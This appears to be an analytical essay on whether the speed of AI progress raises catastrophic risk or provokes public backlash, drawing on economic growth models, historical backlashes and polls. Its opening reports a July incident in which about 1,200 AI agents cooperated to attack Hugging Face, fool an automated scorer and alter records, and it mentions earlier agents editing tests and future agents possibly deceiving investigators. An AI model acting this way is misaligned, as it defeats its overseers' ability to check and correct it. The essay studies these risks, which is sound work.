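Rapid progress can leave people expecting the failures of older systems. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator Ajeya Cotra recalls that six months earlier, the typical known cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or found a file of answers. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and was wrong about the scale, the motive and the attempts to alter records. If AI had taken five years to make the same progress, somebody would probably have caught a dozen agents cooperating before 1,200 did it, and companies would have had time to change how they supervised agents. The incident is therefore direct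 evidence that capable systems were poorly supervised, and weaker, circumstantial evidence that speed is dangerous.

Amodei is more concerned about the next such incident. He argues that a group of agents with similar goals and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for this. Cotra worries that there may not be another warning as clear, because the agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and future ones might try to fool human investigators. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordinated limits on the rate of progress.

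### Objections

Defences can also speed up. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help repair it, and Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital fields. They also cite a case in which AI systems found a better solution to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. If safety work accelerates as much as everything else, the gap in premise 1 does not exist.

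In biology, defense would almost certainly lag behind attack. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas each dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to someone. Even in computer security, defenders need time to install fixes. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points to the short time defenders have before models that anyone can download match Claude Mythos.

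Safety research may also benefit less from AI than other AI research does. AI makes the fastest gains on problems with a clear score, and there is no clear score for whether a model is honest. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, labeled by experienced researchers, and found that models were worse than humans at picking the better proposal. This is weak evidence, however. TASTE's creators confirmed that the humans agreed more than chance would predict only after discussing their ratings, which the models had no chance to do.

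Another objection is that people respond more quickly to sudden threats than to gradual ones. Governments paid for and approved Covid vaccines within a year, but have argued about climate change for decades. If AI advanced slowly, each new model might seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, and people could get used to risks they would never have accepted all at once. Amodei's experience lends this some support. For years he found it hard to interest policymakers in the risks of AI, and many became more open to action after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to computer security.

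A response that starts quickly is useful only if it finishes in time. Amodei himself worries that the early measures are at least a year behind the technology. Shock can help people agree to act, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to write a law, train inspectors or build a vaccine factory. The objection is strongest against very slow progress, and gives little reason to prefer progress so fast that the next system arrives before the response to the last one is finished.

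The most serious objection to premise 1 is that a slower pace might only postpone the same failures. If a company learns to supervise its agents only after they have attacked somebody, developing such agents later would presumably just delay the attack. Extra time is also useless if researchers have nothing to study. Amodei dismissed the calls for a pause in 2023 for this reason, and compares safety research on the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

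He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, slowing down helps most during this period, and a much earlier slowdown might have achieved little. It also helps only if companies spend the time on safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, would use it to study how models work internally, give outside auditors practice, investigate individual incidents in depth and prepare for biological attacks.

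Delay carries risks even when people use the time well. If models that could help a terrorist are around for two more years, terrorists have two more years to use them. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the work done in that time prevents more harm than the longer exposure causes.

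## Growth models of total risk

Economists have built mathematical models of the trade-off between taking time to finish safety work and staying exposed to danger for longer. The best known, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, implies that faster technological progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. The mathematics is fairly simple, but whether it applies to AI depends on assumptions that can't be settled mathematically.

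### Hazard rates and standing still

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over a period. A hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year gives an X of 0.01 over ten years and 1 over a thousand. The chance of surviving the period is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. When X is small, the chance of catastrophe is almost equal to it, so an X of 0.01 means a 99 per cent chance of survival. When X is 1, the chance of survival is 37 per cent rather than zero, because X includes later risk even in cases where a catastrophe has already happened.

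A civilisation whose hazard rate never falls will eventually be destroyed, however low the rate is. At 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. It can last indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough that X, the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, is finite. If the rate started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, X would come to about 0.14, and the chance of lasting forever would be 87 per cent.

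Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting technological progress would not make humanity safe. If technology stopped advancing today, nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer pathogens would still exist, so the hazard rate would stay above zero. They argue that going backwards wouldn't help either. The hazard rate may have been much lower in 1924, but if a disaster returned the world to its condition then, people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe. Natural catastrophes add little to the danger, since by an estimate they cite, the chance that one causes human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

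*Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes a related point about the anti-nuclear movement. The economy kept growing while nuclear power was delayed, so people burned more coal, which the campaigners had not asked for. If AI stopped improving now, people would likewise go on using existing systems to spread disinformation and automate jobs. These harms are real, though far less severe than extinction. The essay concludes that progress and stasis both carry risks that people have to compare, without claiming that progress is safer.

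The danger of halting growth depends on today's hazard rate, which nobody knows. The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper uses 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In a 2020 comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post by Aschenbrenner (under the username leopold), Trammell used 1 per cent a century as an illustration, about a tenth of that rate. He guessed that most of this risk came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, so halting growth might reduce it only to 0.8 per cent a century.

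At a risk of 0.8 per cent a century, however, a civilisation that halted growth would have an even chance of lasting more than 8,000 years. In *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress), Aschenbrenner warns that a stagnant world would remain at high risk until a nuclear war or environmental catastrophe doomed it. That may be true of stagnation lasting millennia, but it is a poor argument against a two-year pause.

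### Passing through danger faster

State risk is the risk the world faces for as long as it stays at a given technology level. Suppose all risk is of this kind, and the world spends 50 years at each of three technology levels before reaching one that is perfectly safe. The hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year at the first level, 0.4 per cent at the second and 0.1 per cent at the third. X, the hazard rate summed over time, is then 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the chance of survival is 74 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends 25 years at each level, so X falls to 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to 86 per cent.

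People living in the faster world might find this hard to believe. They reach the most dangerous level after 25 years instead of 50, so they accumulate 0.125 of risk in the first 50 years, compared with 0.05 in the slower world. But by year 50 they have passed that level, while the slower world is just entering it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the general result by adding up risk by technology level instead of by year. Call the technology level A, the hazard rate at that level h(A), and the speed at which technology passes through it v(A). Added up over time,

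X = ∫ h(A) dt.

Speed is the change in technology per unit of time, so a small step dA takes a time of dA/v(A). Substituting this for dt gives

X = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA.

The hazard rate at each level is fixed, so doubling the speed at every level halves X. Speeding up over only part of the range reduces the risk from that part and leaves the rest unchanged.

The result helps only if the world is heading towards safety. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite and remains infinite when halved. The result also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with the calendar instead of with technology. After t years, these measures have divided the hazard rate by (1 + t)², while technology has multiplied it by (1 + t)^k. If k is one half, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 14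 per cent. If k is one and a half, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because technology offsets too much of the safety measures' effect.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these examples it resembles. Advances in the technology may themselves make it safer, or making it safe may take more time than faster progress allows.

### Risk from the step itself

One commenter on leopold's post compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through rain. Running helps because it shortens the time in the rain. But if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, the commenter noted, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

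Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology and ends once the world has taken it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing new technology is like playing Russian roulette. In this model, developing the same technologies faster doesn't change the total risk. Only stopping permanently reduces it, because the later technologies are never developed.

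Speed matters if hurried steps are more dangerous than careful ones. Suppose the transition hazard per year is proportional to v^ζ, where v is speed and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly haste adds to the danger. Since a given stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/v, the total transition risk is proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Russian roulette. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total, perhaps because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. If ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in speed (it rises more than proportionally), and going faster increases the total. If an outside review of an AI model takes four months however often companies release new ones, that is a reason to expect ζ to be above 1 for AI.

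An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of risk combine. The world crosses a fixed stretch of technology at speed s, where the present speed is 1. State risk over the stretch is assumed to be 0.2/s, since doubling the speed halves the exposure. With ζ equal to 2, the transition hazard per year rises with the square of speed. The crossing takes 1/s times as long, so total transition risk is proportional to s, and is assumed here to be 0.05s.

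| Speed (s) | State risk (0.2/s) | Transition risk (0.05s) | Cumulative risk (X) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.000 | 0.005 | 2.005 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 78% |

The safest speed is 2. Below it, speeding up reduces state risk more than it increases transition risk, and above it the reverse is true. As s approaches zero, X grows without limit because the crossing takes ever longer. If ζ were 1 instead, transition risk would be a constant 0.05, so going faster would always reduce X and there would be no safest speed.

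In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the trade-off can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that any state risk keeps it positive. The passage is reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. They add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

The safest rate of progress can be positive and still slower than today's. If state risk in the example were a sixteenth as large, at 0.0125/s, the safest speed would be 0.5 and slowing down would reduce risk. Accelerationists who cite the paper to argue for going faster therefore need to show that the present speed is below the safest one, which is a factual claim about the size of the two risks.

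The comparison also depends on the time horizon. Suppose the crossing takes 50 years at present speed and leads to a safe world, and the state hazard stays at 0.4 per cent a year throughout. A world that stops at the start accumulates 0.20 of risk in those 50 years, compared with 0.25 for one that continues. Stopping becomes the more dangerous choice only after about 62 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if present risk is low and advanced AI creates a very high peak. If today's hazard rate is 0.01 per cent a year and the crossing adds 0.5 to X, stopping would be safer for the first 5,000 years.

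### Richer societies and safety

Aschenbrenner's original explanation for why the hazard rate would eventually fall was wealth. People struggling to make a living spend little on reducing remote dangers. As they grow richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with development a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed one.

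In the 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, inventors could work on ordinary technology or on safety technology, and existential risk rose and then fell as the economy grew. He conceded that if danger increased too quickly with the size of the economy, catastrophe might be unavoidable. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, explained that growth could still be worthwhile in this model because it makes each year more dangerous at first but shortens the time until people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Clancy also drew a more cautious lesson from such models. If societies give safety more weight as they grow richer, safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth, other things being equal.

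According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model tied risk to consumption, whereas technological growth probably drives the worst risks. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard rate depend directly on the technology level, and they believe this model withstands his criticism. They also added the change of variables, which involves no economics, and the analysis of transition risk. They wrote at the time that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or speed itself adds to the danger. The December 2025 abstract instead describes a risk-minimising growth rate, which the world could presumably exceed.

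The 2024 model shows how wealth might produce safety. A planner chooses what share of the economy's potential output people consume and what share they give up to reduce risk. In the simulation, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard rate, but halving the share consumed cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety therefore consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard rate.

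Whether the planner chooses this depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. The simulation uses 1.5, a common estimate, at which each doubling adds about 70 per cent as much as the one before. The planner spends nothing on safety at first and later gives up a growing share of consumption for it. The hazard rate falls fast enough to leave any chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1.

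The simulated hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year in 2024, peaks at just under 0.2 per cent about 25 years later and then declines. In the long run it falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving forever, counted from 2024, is about 65 per cent. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain but would matter enormously to anyone who values the very long future.

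These models treat policy as a single decision for the whole world. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that this is "assuming away approximately all of the problem", in a criticism quoted by a commenter under leopold's post in 2020. By the same reasoning, he argued, the world would have no nuclear arsenals, and after SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of humanity, so most of the benefit of its safety spending goes to foreigners. Politicians care more about their own terms of office than about what happens afterwards. Governments that fear conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are.

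The model needs a single planner, but not an especially far-sighted one, since the simulation discounts the future by 2 per cent a year. Shulman's objection does not affect the change-of-variables result, which involves no planner. But without a planner, or something that serves the same function, there is much less reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion about policy depends on the policy being good. They write that slowing down could reduce cumulative risk only if a policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth, but Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are normal.

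The draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) replaces the planner with competitors. If racing makes them richer, they still eventually become rich enough to stop. But the outcome is often worse than a planner would choose, and teams racing to build powerful AI may invest too little in safety. A leader with a large advantage does better because it can be careful and still win.

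According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk of extinction may also reduce people's incentive to prevent it. The paper argues that the risk makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may not arrive. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the effect is slight, equivalent to raising a discount rate from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent. It could be very large at the hazard rates that some people expect from AI.

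### Models of AI

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the growth AI might bring. In one of their examples, AI raises economic growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. If γ is 1, the planner accepts up to a 45 per cent chance that everyone dies at once. If γ is 1.5, the limit is 0.28 per cent. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) The difference is so large because, when γ is above 1, the satisfaction people can get from consumption has an upper limit, however wealthy they become.

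In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the assumption that makes a rich society buy safety therefore also makes it reluctant to take risks with AI to become richer. The two papers differ more over what happens if nobody builds advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner assume that humanity would then face no risk of extinction. In the December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise this kind of assumption, which is common in the literature. If AI could help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, a planner should accept somewhat more risk from AI than the 0.28 per cent figure suggests.

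Growiec and Prettner also describe a case in which greater wealth never leads to greater safety. An AI system takes control of the economy, and its values become fixed before anyone notices that growth is increasing the hazard rate. Since the AI spends nothing on safety, the Kuznets curve never turns down. Extinction is then certain, and faster growth brings it closer. In the simplest version, humanity's expected survival time is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves it.

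*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a much shorter period, the 18 months in which an AI company's systems progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current system, and part from advancing to a stronger one. The second part depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast, as in Russian roulette. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only prolongs the danger from existing systems, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first result implies.

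A pause can reduce total risk if safety research is productive. Suppose a month of research removes a fraction m of the remaining cumulative risk, R, and operating the current model for another month adds a risk of w. A short pause then reduces total risk if m × R is greater than w. Gan takes most of the key numbers from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example puts the probability of losing control of AI during those 18 months at 75 per cent, which corresponds to an initial R of 1.39. At the start, operating the current model adds a risk of only 0.002 a month, while a month of research at the usual level removes about 8 per cent of later risk, so a month's pause removes roughly fifty times as much risk as it adds. By about month 16, a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the current model has become very dangerous and most of the steps that research could have made safer have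 already happened.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose the figure of 8 per cent so that a one-year pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, the reduction the AI Futures Project judged that strict outside safety assessments could achieve. The model is therefore not evidence that a pause would have this effect. But even if research were much less productive, removing only 0.2 per cent of later risk each month, a pause at the start of the period would more than break even.

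Two other assumptions matter more: that the first models in the period are nearly harmless, and that lessons learned from them still apply to much stronger models. If, as models improve, half of that knowledge becomes useless and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start to the ninth month. This resembles Amodei's argument that a slowdown is most useful once models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them.

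Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly hazard and keep any delay to progress within a year, so that a rival can't catch up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no allocation of the company's computing power can meet both limits.

| Model | If development stops | What brings safety | Effect of going faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Risk from existing technology continues | Wealth, and perhaps technology itself | Less total risk, up to some speed |
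| Growiec and Prettner | No risk of extinction | AI with good values that corrects its own goals as it learns more | More wealth, but earlier extinction if AI neglects safety |
| Gan | Risk from the current AI model continues | Research, which takes time | Less exposure to current models, but less research before stronger ones arrive |

### Which assumptions fit AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare worlds in which technology as a whole moves faster or slower. A slowdown in AI is narrower, since researchers could go on developing vaccines and clean energy, though without the help of better AI. Even if a one-year pause in AI halted all technology, it would add only about 0.001 to X at their hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, lowering the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On that figure, a short pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by even slightly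 more than that. A pause would also do harm that X does not include, such as the deaths that earlier medical advances would have prevented.

The timescales also don't match well. The wealth effect in the 2024 simulation works over decades and centuries, whereas the AI transition in Gan's model takes a year and a half. A commenter on leopold's post noted that if advanced AI arrives within the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth may never materialise. AI could make people rich much sooner, but they would still have to turn their wealth into working safety measures before the most dangerous systems arrived.

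Current models may also be more dangerous than Gan assumes, as the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents suggests. The more dangerous existing models are, the more risk each month of delay adds. This would favour speed only if the next models reduced the danger, for example by improving defences faster than they helped attackers. If they increased it, reaching them sooner would help only if safety followed soon after.

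Gan's assumptions seem more realistic for deciding whether a stretch of AI progress should take two years or four, because safety research takes time and today's systems are probably far less dangerous than their successors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is more useful for judging a halt that might last for centuries, because the small risks of stagnation add up over that time.

### Backlash in the models

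None of these models includes a backlash. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, regulation becomes stricter because people are richer, not because they are angry. The company in Gan's model obeys whatever rule the regulator sets. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a benevolent planner decides whether to build the technology, and humans cannot interfere after an AI takeover.

The models can include a backlash, but its effect depends on what the protesters achieve. If they get governments to spend more on safety, the hazard rate at each technology level falls, and so does X. If they only slow progress, state risk rises, while transition risk may fall. If they stop progress permanently, the transition risks ahead disappear but the state risk never ends. Premise 3 of the precondition argument, that a backlash turns a manageable danger into the worst outcome, requires slowing or stopping progress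 to have a large effect, or some further harm, such as a war, that the models leave out.

The models also conflict with premise 4. In all of them, a catastrophe can happen without any backlash, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's it is certain if technology stops advancing for good. But this follows from the assumption that every technology level has a hazard rate above zero, so it is not independent evidence against the premise. A defender could reply that the precondition argument concerns only catastrophes from AI. The nuclear weapons and pathogens that make a stagnant world dangerous would then not count, and whether slow progress is safe would depend on how dangerous AI is when it advances slowly.

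## Whether fast progress produces a backlash

Premise 2 holds that fast progress turns people against a technology. None of the growth models can test this, so history and opinion polls are better guides. Both show that people do turn against technologies, but it is much harder to show that the speed of progress is the reason.

### Four possible triggers

Fast progress is only one possible cause of a backlash. People may also fear for their jobs, react to an accident, or distrust the companies and governments in charge. These causes often occur together, but each should leave different evidence.

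If pace is the trigger, opposition should grow when progress speeds up and ease when it slows, even among people whose jobs are safe and when nothing has gone wrong. If job loss is the trigger, opposition should be strongest among workers a machine can replace, and weaker where they can easily find other work. If an accident is the trigger, opposition should rise suddenly from a known date, including among people with no economic stake. If distrust is the trigger, people who face the same technology at the same speed should react differently depending on what they think of those in charge, and their views should shift when different people take charge.

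Fast progress could also cause a backlash indirectly, through the other triggers. It may put many people out of work at once, and hurried engineers make more mistakes. Premise 2 could then be true even if nobody objected to speed itself. But a government that knew job loss was the trigger might prevent a backlash by protecting workers, without slowing the technology.

### Threshing machines

In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. The unrest, named after an imaginary leader called Captain Swing, grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking across 45 counties. The army put it down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The workers had a strong motive, because threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and one person with a horse-powered machine could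 do the work of five.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, many of them for farms on sale or to let, and added the machines listed in agricultural surveys. They matched these to riot records for 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

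Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so simply comparing parishes with and without machines could mislead. Caprettini and Voth avoided this problem by comparing parishes by soil type. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with clay soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the workers' mood. Those parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830 but had fewer riots from then on. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

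The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Applied to the 600 or so machines in the data, the estimate implies about 3,800 riots, more than took place. Most machines also went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents about nine machines, and each of those caused less than one riot on average.

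Two further findings suggest that workers were reacting to the loss of their livelihoods. The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth consider both findings suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to either.

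The pace of change explains the riots less well. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before they began. Caprettini and Voth describe a rapid loss of work, but they counted machines without measuring how quickly they arrived, so a parish that got one in 1805 looks the same in their data as a parish that got one in 1829. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

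### Robots and the radical right

The reaction to industrial robots was quieter and appeared in elections. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, using seven waves of the European Social Survey.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the same region before robots spread, because a person's current job can hide the effect of robots. Someone who would once have worked in a car factory but now waits tables appears to be safe from robots, although robots may be the reason for the change. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots at the time. In an earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (2019),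 they used the pace of adoption in other countries to isolate the part of each country's adoption that its own circumstances did not cause.

According to Bocconi University, where all three work, the main result is that a person at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person at the 25th. This is a large effect, since average support was about 5 per cent. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was especially uneven, the gap reached 6.5 points. PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) quotes another figure from the paper, a rise of 2.8 points from a baseline of 4.8 per cent, and adds that the effect on support for the radical left was a third as strong.

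Pace matters in this study because faster adoption increases people's exposure, and increases it most for those whose jobs a robot could do. The study therefore measures how quickly automation threatens particular workers, not a general dislike of rapid change. The threat can shift votes even without job loss. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* describes evidence that workers who kept their jobs through automation became more likely to vote for the populist right, perhaps because they feared losing status.

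These votes were probably not a backlash in the sense that premise 2 requires. Radical-right parties offered voters protection from imports and immigrants more than from robots. If AI has the same effect, rapid progress could make politics angrier without slowing AI. Interviewed for *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022), Stanig also warned against treating economic distress as the only or main reason for the radical right's success. He suspects that the reaction favored the right partly because trade unions had declined.

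### American nuclear power

Nuclear power in the United States is the usual example of a boom that the public stopped. The dates do not support the popular account, in which utilities were building reactors as fast as they could until part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

Orders rose sharply in the mid-1960s and peaked at about 40 reactors in 1973. Utilities ordered 28 in 1974 and only 13 over the next four years. By the time of the accident they had cancelled roughly 40 reactors in all, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

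Weak demand was one reason. Americans' use of electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every decade, and utilities had planned for this to continue. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to around 3 per cent, and utilities put off coal plants as well as nuclear ones. High interest rates were another problem for plants that could take ten years to build.

Construction costs had also been rising since before the oil shock. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that the cost per unit of capacity, excluding interest, more than doubled between American reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Rising costs and weak demand had therefore ended the boom several years before Three Mile Island.

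The backlash was still partly responsible, because opponents helped to raise the costs. In 1971 campaigners against the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to review the environmental effects of reactors properly, which delayed licences. Many critics distrusted the commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, an arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. Analysts still disagree about how much of the cost increase came from public pressure and how much from ordinary engineering trouble. In 1976, though, voters in California and six other states rejected ballot measures that would have restricted nuclear power.

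Speed probably hurt the industry more directly. In 1966 utilities were ordering reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, when no commercial reactor in the country produced even 300. They had little chance to learn from smaller plants before committing to large ones, and later had to make expensive changes to half-built reactors. Haste can therefore end a boom by raising costs, even if the public doesn't object.

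The accident still led regulators to stop issuing operating licences for about a year and to impose new requirements, including better evacuation plans. At Shoreham on Long Island, local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and in 1989 the owner agreed to give up the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially. But utilities completed many of the reactors already under construction, and American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990.

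Germany shows more clearly that an accident can set off a backlash without rapid progress. It had not opened a new nuclear plant for two decades when the Fukushima disaster struck Japan in March 2011, yet within months the German parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Germany had had a large anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, so the accident added urgency to existing distrust.

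People study cases like these because a backlash occurred, so the cases can't show how often fast growth leads to one. Smartphones spread faster than threshing machines or reactors and met no comparable backlash. Caprettini and Voth themselves note that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare so far.

### American opinion on AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The gap was widest in a Pew Research Center survey, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

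Most Americans also say AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults said so in a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Only 8 per cent said "too slow". This seems to support premise 2, but people who dislike AI for any reason are likely to say it is developing too fast.

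The figure also barely moved during a year in which progress accelerated. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent for February, and YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent around the beginning of June. The pollsters' different wording and methods could hide a small change, but probably not a surge. There is no sign of a surge after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, either.

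Pew has asked about concern and excitement over AI every year since 2021, so its series is the best available test of whether public opinion follows the pace of progress. The table, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
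|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT introduced millions of people to it, and then stopped rising. If people were reacting to the pace of progress, the national figure should have kept rising, because progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026. Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, but this probably doesn't explain the jump, since Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found a sudden shift over the same period in its own surveys and little change afterwards. People seem to have reacted more to AI's arrival in their lives than to its rate of improvement, which few can observe.

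Average concern has been stable, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups live with the same pace of progress, so jobs are a likelier explanation for the difference. People at the start of their careers have more to lose from a shrinking job market. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 per cent, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 rose from 69 to 72 per cent.

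These are mostly fears about the future. Smith (2026) finds in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment has been growing faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is not what we would expect from a general collapse in those jobs. If large losses do come, the present figures may be of little use in predicting how people will respond.

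Not every poll shows stable opinion. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), the share of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 per cent. Pew's question might miss such a change, because people who were already more concerned than excited can become much more worried without changing their answer. The Quinnipiac figure is therefore the best polling evidence for premise 2. However, it doesn't show what caused the rise, and more people were also using AI that year.

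### Distrust and local grievances

Distrust is widespread, though much of it isn't new. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

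In 2024 Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies, according to The Washington Times (2026), but their views diverged after a Republican administration that favours rapid AI development took office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) records a similar change in confidence that the government can regulate AI.

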